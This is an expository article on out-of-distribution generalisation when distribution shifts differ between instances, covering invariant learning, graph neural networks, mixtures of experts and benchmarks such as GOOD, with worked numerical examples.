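# Out-of-distribution generalisation when the distribution shift differs from one instance to the next

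## Distribution shift, environments and graph models

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. A simple example uses a data set, hosted by the University of Wisconsin, that contains the web pages and hyperlinks of the computer science departments at Cornell, Texas, Washington and Wisconsin. Craven and Slattery, who made the data set, wanted programs that could recognise types of page, such as student home pages and course pages. They trained on three of the universities and tested on the fourth. Each department has its own templates, course names and linking habits, so a rule that works well at three of them may do badly at the fourth.

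Pages on the new site may differ from the old ones in different ways. One professor's page may contain the familiar words but hardly any links, while a course page may have the familiar links but many terms that appeared on no training page. Most methods assume that moving to a new university changes every page in the same way. A shift is instance-level when its kind or strength varies from page to page, or from one molecule or image to the next. Work on instance-level shifts borrows nearly all its vocabulary from the standard theory, which was built for shared changes, so that vocabulary is introduced first.

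### Training and test distributions

An instance has an input X, such as the words and links of a page, and a label Y, such as the page's category. In the usual formal setup, described in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the training data are independent draws from a distribution P_train(X, Y) and the test data come from a distribution P_test(X, Y). A distribution shift occurs whenever the two distributions differ.

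Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model f with the smallest average loss on the n training instances,

(1/n) · Σ_i loss(f(x_i), y_i),

where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If P_train equals P_test and there are enough data, this average is a good guide to the loss on new instances, and ERM does well. If the distributions differ, ERM may settle on a model that suits only the old one. No training method escapes this problem entirely. As Yu and colleagues point out, a model cannot generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data, so every method has to assume something about the shifts it will meet.

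One common way to classify distribution shifts is by which factor of P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) changes. In a covariate shift, the input distribution changes, so P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

Suppose the word "homework" appears on 30% of pages at the training universities, and 90% of those are course pages. If it appears on only 5% of pages at a new university, but 90% of those are still course pages, the shift is a covariate shift. The rule that pages with the word are usually course pages still holds, but the classifier can use it less often. If the word is as common as before, but only 40% of the pages with it are course pages because students post their solutions on their home pages, the shift is a concept shift and the rule is wrong.

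Real data seldom contain either kind of shift alone. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a widely used graph benchmark, define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) held fixed. They acknowledge that their own concept-shift data do not meet this definition, because they create the shift by tying an irrelevant attribute to the label, which inevitably changes P(X) too. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that properly separating the two kinds requires either synthetic graphs or artificial features added to real ones. Reported "concept shift" on real graphs is therefore best read as mostly concept shift.

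### Environments, invariant features and spurious features

An environment is a group of data assumed to come from a single distribution, such as the pages of one university. If P_e is the distribution of environment e, the training distribution is a weighted mixture, P_train = Σ_e w_e · P_e. The test distribution is another mixture, which may include environments absent from training.

The standard illustration is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes colour and label as strongly correlated within each environment, with the correlation flipping between environments. Some invented numbers show how this affects ERM. Let the label be whether the digit is below five. Suppose that colour matches the label in 95 per cent of pictures in one training environment and 85 per cent in another of equal size, and that the handwriting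 is bad enough that the best rule based on shape is right 88 per cent of the time in both. A rule based on colour alone is right on 90 per cent of the pooled data, so ERM selects it over the shape rule. In a test environment where colour matches the label in only 10 per cent of pictures, the colour rule's accuracy falls to 10 per cent, while the shape rule's stays at 88 per cent.

Here shape is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and colour is a spurious feature, because its relation to the label changes. This difference is not visible in the pooled data, but someone who knows which environment each picture came from can see it, since the colour rule's accuracy falls from 95 per cent in one environment to 85 per cent in the other while the shape rule's stays the same. Most invariant learning methods use some form of this comparison. It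 works only if the training environments already differ in the relevant way. If colour had matched the label on 95 pictures in 100 in both training environments, knowing each picture's environment would not have helped to tell the two kinds of feature apart. Gui and colleagues state that the shift between training and test data, though larger, should resemble the shifts among the training environments.

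Researchers use structural causal models to explain why one feature is stable and another is not. A structural causal model is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A helps to produce B. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from the variables pointing to it plus some noise. In the diagram that Ye and colleagues use for pictures, two hidden factors produce the image but only one of them produces the label. For example, a picture of an aeroplane keeps the label "airplane" whatever the aeroplane's colour and whether it is flying or parked.

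Yu and colleagues reproduce a three-line example from the paper that introduced invariant risk minimisation, a well-known training method:

- X_inv = noise with variance E²
- Y = X_inv + noise with variance E²
- X_sp = Y + noise with variance 1

The number E differs between environments. The invariant feature X_inv causes Y, and Y causes the spurious feature X_sp. Regressing Y on X_inv alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on X_sp alone gives a coefficient of 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 2/3 when E = 1 and 8/9 when E = 2.

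Ordinary regression on both features puts a weight of E²/(E² + 1) on X_sp and the rest on X_inv. At E = 2, the weight on the spurious feature is 4/5, and the mean squared error falls from 4 (with X_inv alone) to 0.8. In an environment with little noise, such as E = 0.1, the same weights give an error of about 0.64, whereas X_inv alone would give 0.01. ERM keeps the spurious feature because it was informative in training.

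### Graphs and graph neural networks

Much of the work on instance-level shifts concerns graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write a graph as G = (X, A), where X is a table with one row of features per node and A is the adjacency matrix, which records the pairs of nodes that have an edge. For a university site, the nodes are pages, the features are word counts and the edges are hyperlinks. A graph can differ from the training data in more ways than a plain list of features can, because a shift can affect its topology (fewer links, larger graphs) as well as its features (new vocabulary). Li and colleagues note that the two kinds of shift may occur separately or at once.

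A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node, its representation, by message passing. Every node starts with its own features. In each layer it gathers the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them by a sum or an average, for instance, and updates its own vector:

new h_v = update(h_v, combination of h_u over all neighbours u of v).

The update is a small network with learned weights shared across all nodes. After one layer, a page's vector depends on its own words and those of its neighbours in the graph, and after two layers it also depends on the words of their neighbours. A network with K layers can use information from at most K steps away, unless the designer adds a shortcut such as a virtual node connected to every other node. Deleting one hyperlink can therefore change a page's representation even if the page's text stays the same.

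What counts as an instance depends on the task. In node-level prediction, the model labels each node, and one large graph may contain all the training and test instances. In graph-level prediction, the model labels whole graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. It first pools the node vectors into one vector, often by averaging, and predicts the label from that. For graph-level tasks, researchers often assume that only part of the graph, the causal subgraph, determines the label, and that the rest has the same role as colour in the digit pictures.

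Unlike separate molecules, the nodes of one graph cannot be treated as independent draws from a distribution. Neighbouring nodes share inputs, because each one's features enter into the other's representation, so a change to one page alters the predictions for every page within K steps. Their labels also tend to depend on each other. For example, a page with links from many student pages is more likely than an average page to be a course or department page. Two hundred pages from one university therefore provide less evidence than one page from each of two hundred unrelated sites, and the formal framework, which assumes independent draws, fits node-level tasks only loosely. The dependence also makes it harder to separate one node's shift from its neighbour's.

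### Mixtures of experts

The models so far apply one function to all instances. A mixture of experts has several sub-networks, the experts, and combines their outputs with weights that depend on the input:

output(x) = Σ_k weight_k(x) · expert_k(x).

Another small network, the gate, computes the weights, which are usually non-negative and add up to one. If two experts put the probability that a page is a course page at 0.9 and 0.2, and the gate weights them 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 0.725. The gate may reverse these weights for another page, whereas a plain average would weight the experts equally on every page. In many designs the gate keeps only the one or two largest weights and sets the others to zero, so the remaining experts need not run, which saves computation.

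The gate and experts usually train together on the prediction loss, without labels for which expert suits which instance. Some methods add a term that keeps the experts different from one another or prevents the gate from sending all inputs to one expert. This design is appealing for instance-level shifts because the weights can differ even between two pages from the same university. But the gate also learns from training data, so it may be as unreliable on unfamiliar inputs as any other network.

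### The GOOD benchmark

Many of the experiments on graphs use GOOD (Graph Out-of-Distribution), a collection of 11 data sets by Gui and colleagues. For each data set they chose one or two attributes that should not determine the label, such as the length of a sentence, and built three versions for each attribute: one without a shift, one with a covariate shift and one with a concept shift. To make the covariate version of a real data set, they sorted the instances by the attribute and cut the list into training, validation and test parts, so that the test part contains only values absent from the training part. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) later added the Twitter data set in the table, which is built in the same style. The last two columns give the scores of ERM on covariate shifts, first on test data from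 the training environments and then on the shifted test data. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Twitch and HIV. For those two, the score is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random positive instance above a random negative one, so 50 is equivalent to guessing.

| Data set | Instance | Prediction | Split by | ERM, no shift | ERM, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebKB | web page (node) | one of five page types | university | 38.3 | 14.3 |
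| Twitch | gamer (node) | whether the user streams mature content | language | 70.7 | 49.0 |
| SST2 | sentence (graph) | positive or negative sentiment | sentence length | 89.8 | 81.3 |
| Twitter | sentence (graph) | one of three sentiments | sentence length | – | 57.0 |
| HIV | molecule (graph) | whether it inhibits HIV replication | scaffold | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| HIV | molecule (graph) | the same | number of atoms | 83.7 | 59.9 |
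| Motif | artificial graph | one of three motifs | type of base graph | 92.6 | 68.7 |
| Motif | artificial graph | the same | size of base graph | 92.3 | 51.7 |

In SST2 and Twitter, each word is a node and the edges come from the grammar of the sentence. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) reports that the SST2 split uses graphs of 1 to 7 nodes for training, 8 to 14 for validation and 15 to 56 for testing. The scaffold of a molecule is its two-dimensional structural skeleton. Each Motif graph consists of a small motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) attached to a base graph such as a wheel or a tree. The motif alone determines the label, so Motif is the only one of the six data sets in which the causal subgraph is known for certain. The size split in Motif uses small graphs for training and large ones for testing, while the size split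 in HIV uses large molecules for training and small ones for testing.

The node-level sets come from older collections. Stanford's network library SNAP distributes the Twitch data, which are friendship networks of streamers in six languages. GOOD took its WebKB graphs from *Geom-GCN* (2020), which kept only Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin and sorted their pages into student, project, course, staff and faculty.

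WebKB matches the opening example most closely but provides the weakest evidence. An accuracy of 14.3 per cent is below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five classes, but the shifted test part has only 126 pages, so each page changes accuracy by 0.8 of a percentage point. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) found that published results on these graphs have high standard deviations and that the classes are very unequal in size, with one class in the Texas data containing a single page. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes Twitter's environment labels as far from accurate. A gain of a few points on either data set is much weaker evidence than the same gain on SST2, which has 17,490 sentences in its shifted test part.

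## What it means for a shift to differ between instances

To let the pages of one university shift separately, suppose that each instance i has a hidden variable s_i, its shift variable, which records how that instance came about. Its input and label then come from a distribution that depends on this variable:

(x_i, y_i) ~ P(x, y | s_i).

For a web page, s_i might record that the page has lost half its links but kept the usual vocabulary. s_i can be a single number, a list of changes with their strengths, or a set of proportions. Nobody observes it directly, although x may contain some information about it. The values of s come from one distribution, P_train(s), for training instances and another, P_test(s), for test instances.

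The usual environment setting is the special case in which all instances from one environment have the same s. A shift is instance-level when s varies within an environment. For example, knowing that a page comes from Wisconsin then limits the possible values of s_i but does not determine it. For a node, x_i includes the neighbourhood that the GNN uses.

### Three senses of the term

Papers use the idea of an instance-level shift in three ways. In the most literal, each instance undergoes its own transformation. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2023) give the example of two web pages from a new university, whose content has changed to different degrees. Their paper, *GraphMETRO*, introduces a mixture-of-experts method for graphs. It assumes that each test instance is an instance from the training distribution altered by up to k of K kinds of random transformation, such as removing edges or adding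 noise to features. Here s_i is the list of transformations that instance i has undergone.

A shift can be described as a transformation without being instance-level. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) describes shifts this way, but there a single map T turns the whole training distribution D into a new distribution T(D). By Brenier's theorem, such a map exists between almost any two distributions of numerical inputs. The map may move different points by different amounts, but it always changes two identical pages in the same way, whereas under an instance-level shift one may lose links while the other gains them.

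In a second usage, instances differ in which part of them determines the label. In *Diverse and Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Causal Subgraph–Based Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*, Sun, Hassan and colleagues (2026) observe that two molecules may have the same biological activity because of quite different chemical structures. Here s_i identifies the causal subgraph of molecule i, and the molecule itself need not have been altered. Sun and colleagues assume a covariate shift, with P(y|x) unchanged, so a single rule could in principle label every molecule correctly. The difficulty is learning a rule that recognises all the relevant structures, including those that were rare in training.

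In the third usage, each instance belongs to several hidden environments in its own proportions. For example, in a social network that spans two languages, one user may have 70 per cent of her friends in the German-speaking community and 30 per cent in the English-speaking one, so s_i = (0.7, 0.3), while the next user has (0.1, 0.9).

The bilingual user's 0.7 is a fact about her neighbourhood that one could check by counting her friends, but a weight of 0.7 can also express uncertainty. In *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) model environments that differ in how common certain hidden states are, such as hospitals with different shares of patients in a given condition. Their method gives each new instance weights p(e|x) over the training environments. A weight of 0.7 on one hospital is a judgement of how plausible it is that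 such a patient comes from there.

It matters which sense a paper uses, because a method for one may be useless for another. For example, a model that compensates for missing edges does not help with a molecule whose activity comes from a rare chemical structure.

### The objection that the notion is empty

Averaged over s, the test data follow one ordinary distribution,

P_test(x, y) = Σ_s P_test(s) · P(x, y | s).

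A predictor whose only input is x can do no better than P_test(y|x), which does not contain s, so the hidden variable seems unnecessary. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) gives a version of this result for data from a mixture of tasks. Under squared loss, the best predictor is the average of y given all of its inputs. Any other predictor has the same irreducible expected loss plus a term for its distance from the best one.

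A model from Slavutsky and colleagues illustrates the objection's force. Each instance has a hidden state z, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement x between 0 and 1. The density of x is 1 + α(2x − 1) if z = 1 and 1 − α(2x − 1) if z = 0, so high measurements suggest z = 1. In this example, α = 0.5 and there are two equally common environments, with z = 1 for 20 per cent of instances in the first and 80 per cent in the second. When x = 1, the probability that z = 1 is 43 per cent in the first environment and 92 per cent in the second.

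A plain average of the two gives 68 per cent, which is wrong because x = 1 is evidence for the second environment. The correct weights are 0.35 and 0.65, which give 75 per cent. Slavutsky and colleagues prove that uniform weights stay biased however many training environments there are, so this way of modelling environments needs weights that depend on the instance. But these weights only recover the answer we would get by pooling the two environments and ignoring which one each instance came from. In the pooled data, z = 1 half the time and x = 1 is three times as probable when z = 1, which also gives 75 per cent.

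The objection is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the learner knows the test mixture, when the training data come from a different one. It also assumes that the contents of x are fixed and that only the average over s matters.

### When something reveals the shift

The contents of x matter most in a case like y = x · s, where x and s are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other. For either value of x, the label y is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so no predictor that uses only x can exceed 50 per cent accuracy, whatever its architecture and however much data it has.

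If the model also sees a cue c that equals s, the rule y = x · c makes no errors. If the cue matches s only 90 per cent of the time, the rule is right 90 per cent of the time. Neither x nor c is useful alone, so a model has to combine them. A mixture of experts could do this with one expert that outputs x, another that outputs −x and a gate that reads c. The rule also stays accurate when the proportions of s values change. If s = +1 for 90 per cent of training instances but only 10 per cent of test instances, ERM without the cue learns y = x, and its accuracy falls from 90 to 10 per cent. With a perfect cue, the combined rule stays at 100 per cent.

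The same example shows the difference between instance-level and shared shifts. If all pages of a new site have the same s, one labelled page is enough to determine it, since s = x · y. If each page has its own independent s, labelling more pages from the site gives no information about the s of the next page.

A missing cue sometimes does less harm than this. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) treats an environment's effect as a random amount, zero on average, added to a prediction that all environments share. With no labels from a new environment, the estimate of its effect falls back to the prior, and for normally distributed outcomes the best prediction is the shared part alone. That prediction has a larger error than one made with the effect known, but it is still useful, whereas averaging over s leaves nothing useful when s reverses the meaning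 of x.

A similar case occurs in graphs. A node is homophilic if most of its neighbours share its label and heterophilic if most have a different one. With two classes, the neighbours' features suggest the right class for a homophilic node and the wrong class for a heterophilic one. *Node-wise Filtering in Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses random graphs that contain both kinds. If a linear classifier uses the neighbours' features in the same way for every node, it can separate the homophilic nodes almost perfectly, but its loss on the heterophilic ones stays above a bound that grows with the distance between the classes' average features. If the model reverses the sign of the neighbours' features for heterophilic nodes, one linear classifier separates all nodes with a probability that approaches one as the number of features grows.

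The reversal requires a cue, because the input does not mark which nodes are heterophilic. Han and colleagues give their gate the difference between a node's features and those of its neighbours one and two steps away. A node whose features differ from its neighbours' is probably heterophilic. The node's own features would not be enough, since nodes of both kinds may have similar features.

Real graphs do mix homophilic and heterophilic nodes. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* that over 20 per cent of the nodes in Squirrel and Chameleon, two standard heterophilic test graphs, are homophilic. They also prove that if two nodes differ in homophily but their neighbours have the same average features, the nodes' probabilities of belonging to a given class differ by at most a constant times the difference in homophily. This upper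 limit shows that one rule is safe for nodes with similar homophily, but it does not prove that one rule must fail when homophily varies.

Other instances can sometimes supply the cue. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, ask when a model gains from seeing further unlabelled inputs from the same environment. Their example is a classifier of magnetic resonance images, which should work slightly differently for each brand of scanner. They prove that two conditions are necessary:

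- The further inputs must add information about the environment. If the edge of a single image already gives the brand away, they add nothing.
- The label must depend on the environment even when x is known. Under a pure covariate shift it does not.

The y = x · s example fails the first condition even if a whole site shares one s, because the inputs look the same under both values of s. Sun and colleagues' molecules fail the second because P(y|x) is assumed to be stable, so knowing a molecule's causal subgraph cannot improve on the ideal rule, though it may make that rule easier to learn from limited data. When s varies within an environment, other inputs help only as far as their shift variables are related to s_i. Such relationships are common in graphs. For example, Han and colleagues found communities in the citation network Cora where nearly all links join nodes of the same class, and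 others where fewer than half do.

An experiment on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, suggests that even when a shift differs between instances, good cues for correcting each one separately can be hard to find. A common correction divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, proves for a simple graph neural network that a single temperature is optimal if the shift has the same effect on every node, so separate temperatures can help only if the effects differ. Bahi then added strong feature noise to a random half of the test nodes in artificial graphs and gave each node its own temperature, based on cues such as agreement with its neighbours and instability under small perturbations. The separate temperatures barely improved the model's ability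 to rank its correct predictions above its errors, and a version that used only the model's own outputs did about as well.

### Reusable pieces and the number of environments

A second reply to the objection is that the learner can reuse what training has taught it about each kind of shift, even if the test mixture is new. How much it can reuse depends on how many kinds there are. Wu and colleagues built artificial tests from five shift components (dropped edges, added edges, dropped nodes, random subgraphs and noisy features). If at most two components act on any one node, the node may have no shift (1 type), a single component (5 types) or a pair (10 types), which makes 16 types. They tested 14, leaving out two of the pairs because some combinations are trivial and others may leave an empty graph.

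If each of 100 nodes can have any of the 16 types, there are 16^100 possible assignments, or about 2.6 × 10^120. Wu and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that describing such shifts by environments would require a combinatorial number of environments. A method that treats each assignment as an environment and needs several samples from every one is therefore unworkable.

A large number of possible combinations of shifts does not by itself make learning impossible. There are 5^100 ways to label 100 pages with five types, but page classification is still possible because a classifier learns one rule for a single page and applies it to each. Similarly, if there are 16 types of shift and only a node's own shift matters, 100 nodes provide about six examples of each type on average. Message passing weakens this argument, because a node and four neighbours have 16^5 combinations of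 types, about a million. The argument still partly holds because the network applies the same learned function in every neighbourhood.

A model may not even have to learn the 16 types separately. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study classification when training data lack some combinations of attributes. One of their data sets has pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and in one version the training pictures include every combination except waterbirds on land. They assume that the log-probability of a picture is, apart from a normalising constant, a sum with one term per attribute. The sum for waterbirds on land then equals the sum for landbirds on land, minus the sum for landbirds on water, plus the sum for waterbirds on water.

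By the same arithmetic, six of the 16 types would determine the other ten. The model needs unshifted nodes and nodes with each of the five components alone. Each of the other ten types has two components, and is the sum of the two corresponding single-component types minus the unshifted type.

If each of m attributes can take d values, they form d^m combinations. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, if d is large enough, training on 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations is enough to generalise to all the rest with a probability above 1 − 1/c. Ten attributes with ten values each form ten billion combinations, and the formula gives about 2,500 for a probability of 90 per cent. They also tested the method by removing one combination at a time from the training data and measuring accuracy on the worst combination in the test data. This accuracy averaged 78.7 per cent on the bird pictures,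 against 43.0 for ERM, and 81.8 per cent on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, against 39.0 for ERM.

These results depend on strong conditions. The training data must have attribute labels and include every attribute value that occurs in the test data. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the guarantee does not extend to combinations that the arithmetic cannot produce. Instance-level shifts have no such labels unless researchers create the shifts themselves, as Wu and colleagues do. The effects of graph shifts may also not be additive, because deleting a node deletes its edges, so the effect of dropping edges depends on which nodes are left.

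### Separate scores for separate shifts

The average over s can hide large differences. In Bahi's model, a node with score t gets the confidence σ(t), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), but its true chance of being correct is σ(κt). Here κ measures the effect of the shift, and κ = 1 means no effect. At t = 2 the confidence is 88 per cent. If half of the nodes with this score have κ = 1 and the other half have κ = 0.5, the first half are correct 88 per cent of the time and the second half 73 per cent. Without a cue to tell the halves apart, the best single confidence is 81 per cent, which matches the average for the group but is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

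Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy. They chose four graphs on which GNNs do better overall than networks that ignore the links. When they scored nodes separately by homophily, a standard GNN often did worse than the simpler networks on whichever kind of node was in the minority. Such scores require knowing s, or a stand-in for it, on the test data, and homophily can't be computed without the labels.

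### Related notions

In a subpopulation shift, the same groups occur in training and test data but in different proportions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as Σ_g α_g · P_g and the test distribution as Σ_g β_g · P_g, where g runs over the groups. The weights β are unknown during training, as *Mind the GAP* (2024) notes, so the usual aim is to minimise the loss on the worst group. This protects against every possible β, because the most damaging mixture puts all its weight on that group.

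If s has only a few values, and all of them occur in training, an instance-level shift is formally a subpopulation shift with one group for each value. The two kinds of shift differ only in how many examples share a value of s. In the bird pictures, which have four groups, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images. When the shift differs between instances, a particular combination of changes and strengths may occur only once, and a worst-group loss estimated from one example is of little use.

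Ordinary variety among instances is not a distribution shift. Pages at every university differ in length and vocabulary, but ERM with enough data can handle these differences as long as P_train(s) = P_test(s). Likewise, the distribution of Sun and colleagues' molecules shifts only if the mix of chemical structures or some other property of the inputs changes between training and test.

The standard ways of measuring a shift do not apply to one instance. Ye and colleagues measure two kinds of shift between a training and a test distribution. Diversity shift is the amount of probability on features that occur in only one of them, and correlation shift is the extent to which shared features go with different labels. Both measurements require samples from each distribution, and a single page is too small a sample to estimate either. The page's s_i is a hypothesis about how the page came about,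 and only better predictions can support it.

Label noise can look exactly like an instance-level shift. In the y = x · s example without a cue, the data are the same as if the true label were x and an annotator had mislabelled half of the instances at random. If the annotator made mistakes, a model should predict x and ignore the recorded label, but if the meaning of x really changed, the recorded label is correct. A cue that predicts s is evidence that the meaning changed but does not prove it, because annotators can also make systematic mistakes.

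Adversarial robustness resembles instance-level shift in that each point may move by its own amount. In adversarial training, the model minimises

(1/n) · Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x_i + δ_i), y_i),

so an imagined opponent picks a separate displacement δ_i, of size at most ε, for every instance. In Wasserstein robustness the opponent has a budget for the average displacement instead. With a budget of 0.1, it can move every point by 0.1, or a tenth of the points by 1 and the rest not at all.

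But the opponent chooses each displacement to do the most damage to the model f, whereas s_i comes from P_test(s) regardless of the model. As Slavutsky and colleagues note, methods of this family optimise performance under worst-case perturbations rather than average performance over new environments. In the y = x · s example without a cue, random values of s leave any predictor at 50 per cent accuracy, while an opponent who could choose s after seeing the prediction would reduce that to zero. Much of worst-case training can therefore prepare the model for changes that never happen. It also gives no guarantee for shifts beyond its perturbation budget, and a page that has lost half its links in an ordinary redesign may be well outside that budget.

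## Learning what stays the same across known environments

Invariant learning uses the differences between training environments to determine which shifts are plausible, whereas adversarial training prepares a model for a hypothetical adversary. Let R_e(f) be the risk, or average loss, of a model f in environment e. Three well-known training objectives combine these risks in different ways.

### Three objectives

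Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk:

min over f of max over e of R_e(f).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define groups in advance by label and suspected spurious attribute, such as blond men in the CelebA photographs. Their method, group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group and needs the group labels only during training. It can fail when a large network fits every training picture, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups and there is almost nothing left to improve. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training to minimise average loss (ERM) both reached 41.1 per cent accuracy on the worst test group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting every training picture, group DRO reached 86.7 per cent and ERM 37.8 per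 cent.

A small worst-case loss in training does not make a rule invariant. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a version of Colored MNIST with labels so noisy that the best rule based on shape is right for 75 per cent of pictures in every environment. Colour matches the label for 80 per cent of pictures in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment. The largest training error is 25 per cent for the shape rule and 20 per cent for the colour rule, so group DRO selects the colour rule. The first section's example had less label noise. The largest errors there were 12 per cent for shape and 15 per cent for colour, so group DRO would have selected the shape rule.

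V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises differences between the risks. It minimises their sum plus β times their variance:

Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

With the error rate as the risk, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Sum | Variance | Total at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
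| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.55 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The colour rule has the lower total until β reaches 80. Above that, V-REx selects the shape rule, even though that rule makes more errors in both training environments. In the paper's experiment on these data, V-REx reached 68.7 per cent test accuracy, compared with 22.3 per cent for group DRO and 17.1 per cent for ERM.

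Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the best classifiers for each environment rather than the risks. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts from them:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment.

Each of these constraints contains an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler penalty in practice:

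Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. If slightly raising or lowering w would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative of that environment's loss with respect to w is not zero, and the model is penalised.

The three-line example from the first section, in which X_inv causes Y and Y causes X_sp, shows how this works with two environments, E = 1 and E = 2. The best single coefficient for predicting Y from X_sp in the pooled data is 5/6. With that coefficient, the derivative is +0.83 in the first environment, where smaller outputs would reduce the error, and −0.83 in the second, where larger outputs would. The rule Y = X_inv has a derivative of zero in both.

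V-REx fails on the same example. The invariant rule has mean squared errors of 1 and 4, because Y itself is noisier in the second environment, and their variance is 2.25. The spurious rule has errors of 0.75 and 0.92, with a variance of about 0.007. Both the sum and the variance of its errors are lower, so V-REx selects it for any value of β. The V-REx paper acknowledges that the penalty cannot distinguish a poorly fitted environment from one with noisier labels. Instance-level shifts make this problem worse because they can leave some instances much harder to predict than others.

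Under a pure covariate shift, IRM has no expected advantage over ERM, because P(Y|X) is the same everywhere and the full input already satisfies IRM's constraint. The gains on Colored MNIST also don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks. In the V-REx paper, V-REx, IRM and ERM scored within 1.4 points of one another on each of four image datasets when settings were chosen on the training environments alone.

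### Finding one causal subgraph

For graphs, the stable feature is usually assumed to be a subgraph. In the formulation of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, one network picks a subgraph Ĝ_c and a second predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Given a house attached to a wheel, the first network should return the house. The aim is

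max I(Ĝ_c; Y), with Ĝ_c independent of the environment E,

where the mutual information I(A; B) measures how much A reveals about B.

Graph data sets often have no labels for the environment E, so the CIGA method replaces the independence condition with a comparison between training graphs. If two graphs contain the same motif but come from different environments, their causal subgraphs should resemble each other more than the remainders do. CIGA therefore penalises differences between the subgraphs it picks from graphs of the same class, and similarity between those it picks from different classes. The basic version must be given the size of the causal subgraph, since otherwise it could return the whole graph. A second version doesn't need the size because it also rewards label information in the remainder Ĝ_s, up to the amount in the chosen subgraph Ĝ_c. Any spurious piece wrongly included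 in Ĝ_c reduces this reward.

An earlier method, DIR, creates artificial environments by intervening on the training data and keeps the subgraphs that stay informative in all of them (*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, 2022). It repeatedly takes graphs apart and reassembles the pieces, which makes training complicated.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, limit how much information the model keeps about the graph. Their method, GSAT, gives each edge a probability p of staying in the graph and drops edges at random during training. Each edge adds a penalty of

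p · log(p/r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which is zero when p equals a preset value r, usually 0.7. Keeping an edge for certain costs 0.36, so p rises to 1 only if the edge improves the predictions enough to justify that cost. Edges in irrelevant parts stay near 0.7, and because they are often missing, the model cannot rely on them. GSAT needs no environment labels.

Unlike CIGA and GSAT, LECI needs environment labels. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* adds one penalty if the environment can be predicted from the chosen subgraph and another if the label can be predicted from the remainder. CIGA's second version instead rewards a remainder that predicts the label. The LECI paper justifies the cost of collecting environment labels by citing a proof that generalisation is impossible without extra information. CIGA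 and GSAT are consistent with this proof because they replace the labels with stronger assumptions about how the graphs arise.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, argue that mutual information is too coarse a measure for this purpose. They divide what the causal part C and the spurious part S reveal about the label into four amounts:

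- information that only C provides
- information that only S provides
- redundant information, which either provides
- synergistic information, which appears only when both are known

CIGA rewards label information in the remainder, whether it is unique to the remainder or redundant. But if the causal subgraph C contains everything the graph can reveal about the label, a spurious part has no unique information, so a remainder with unique information must contain part of C. RIG therefore rewards only the redundant information.

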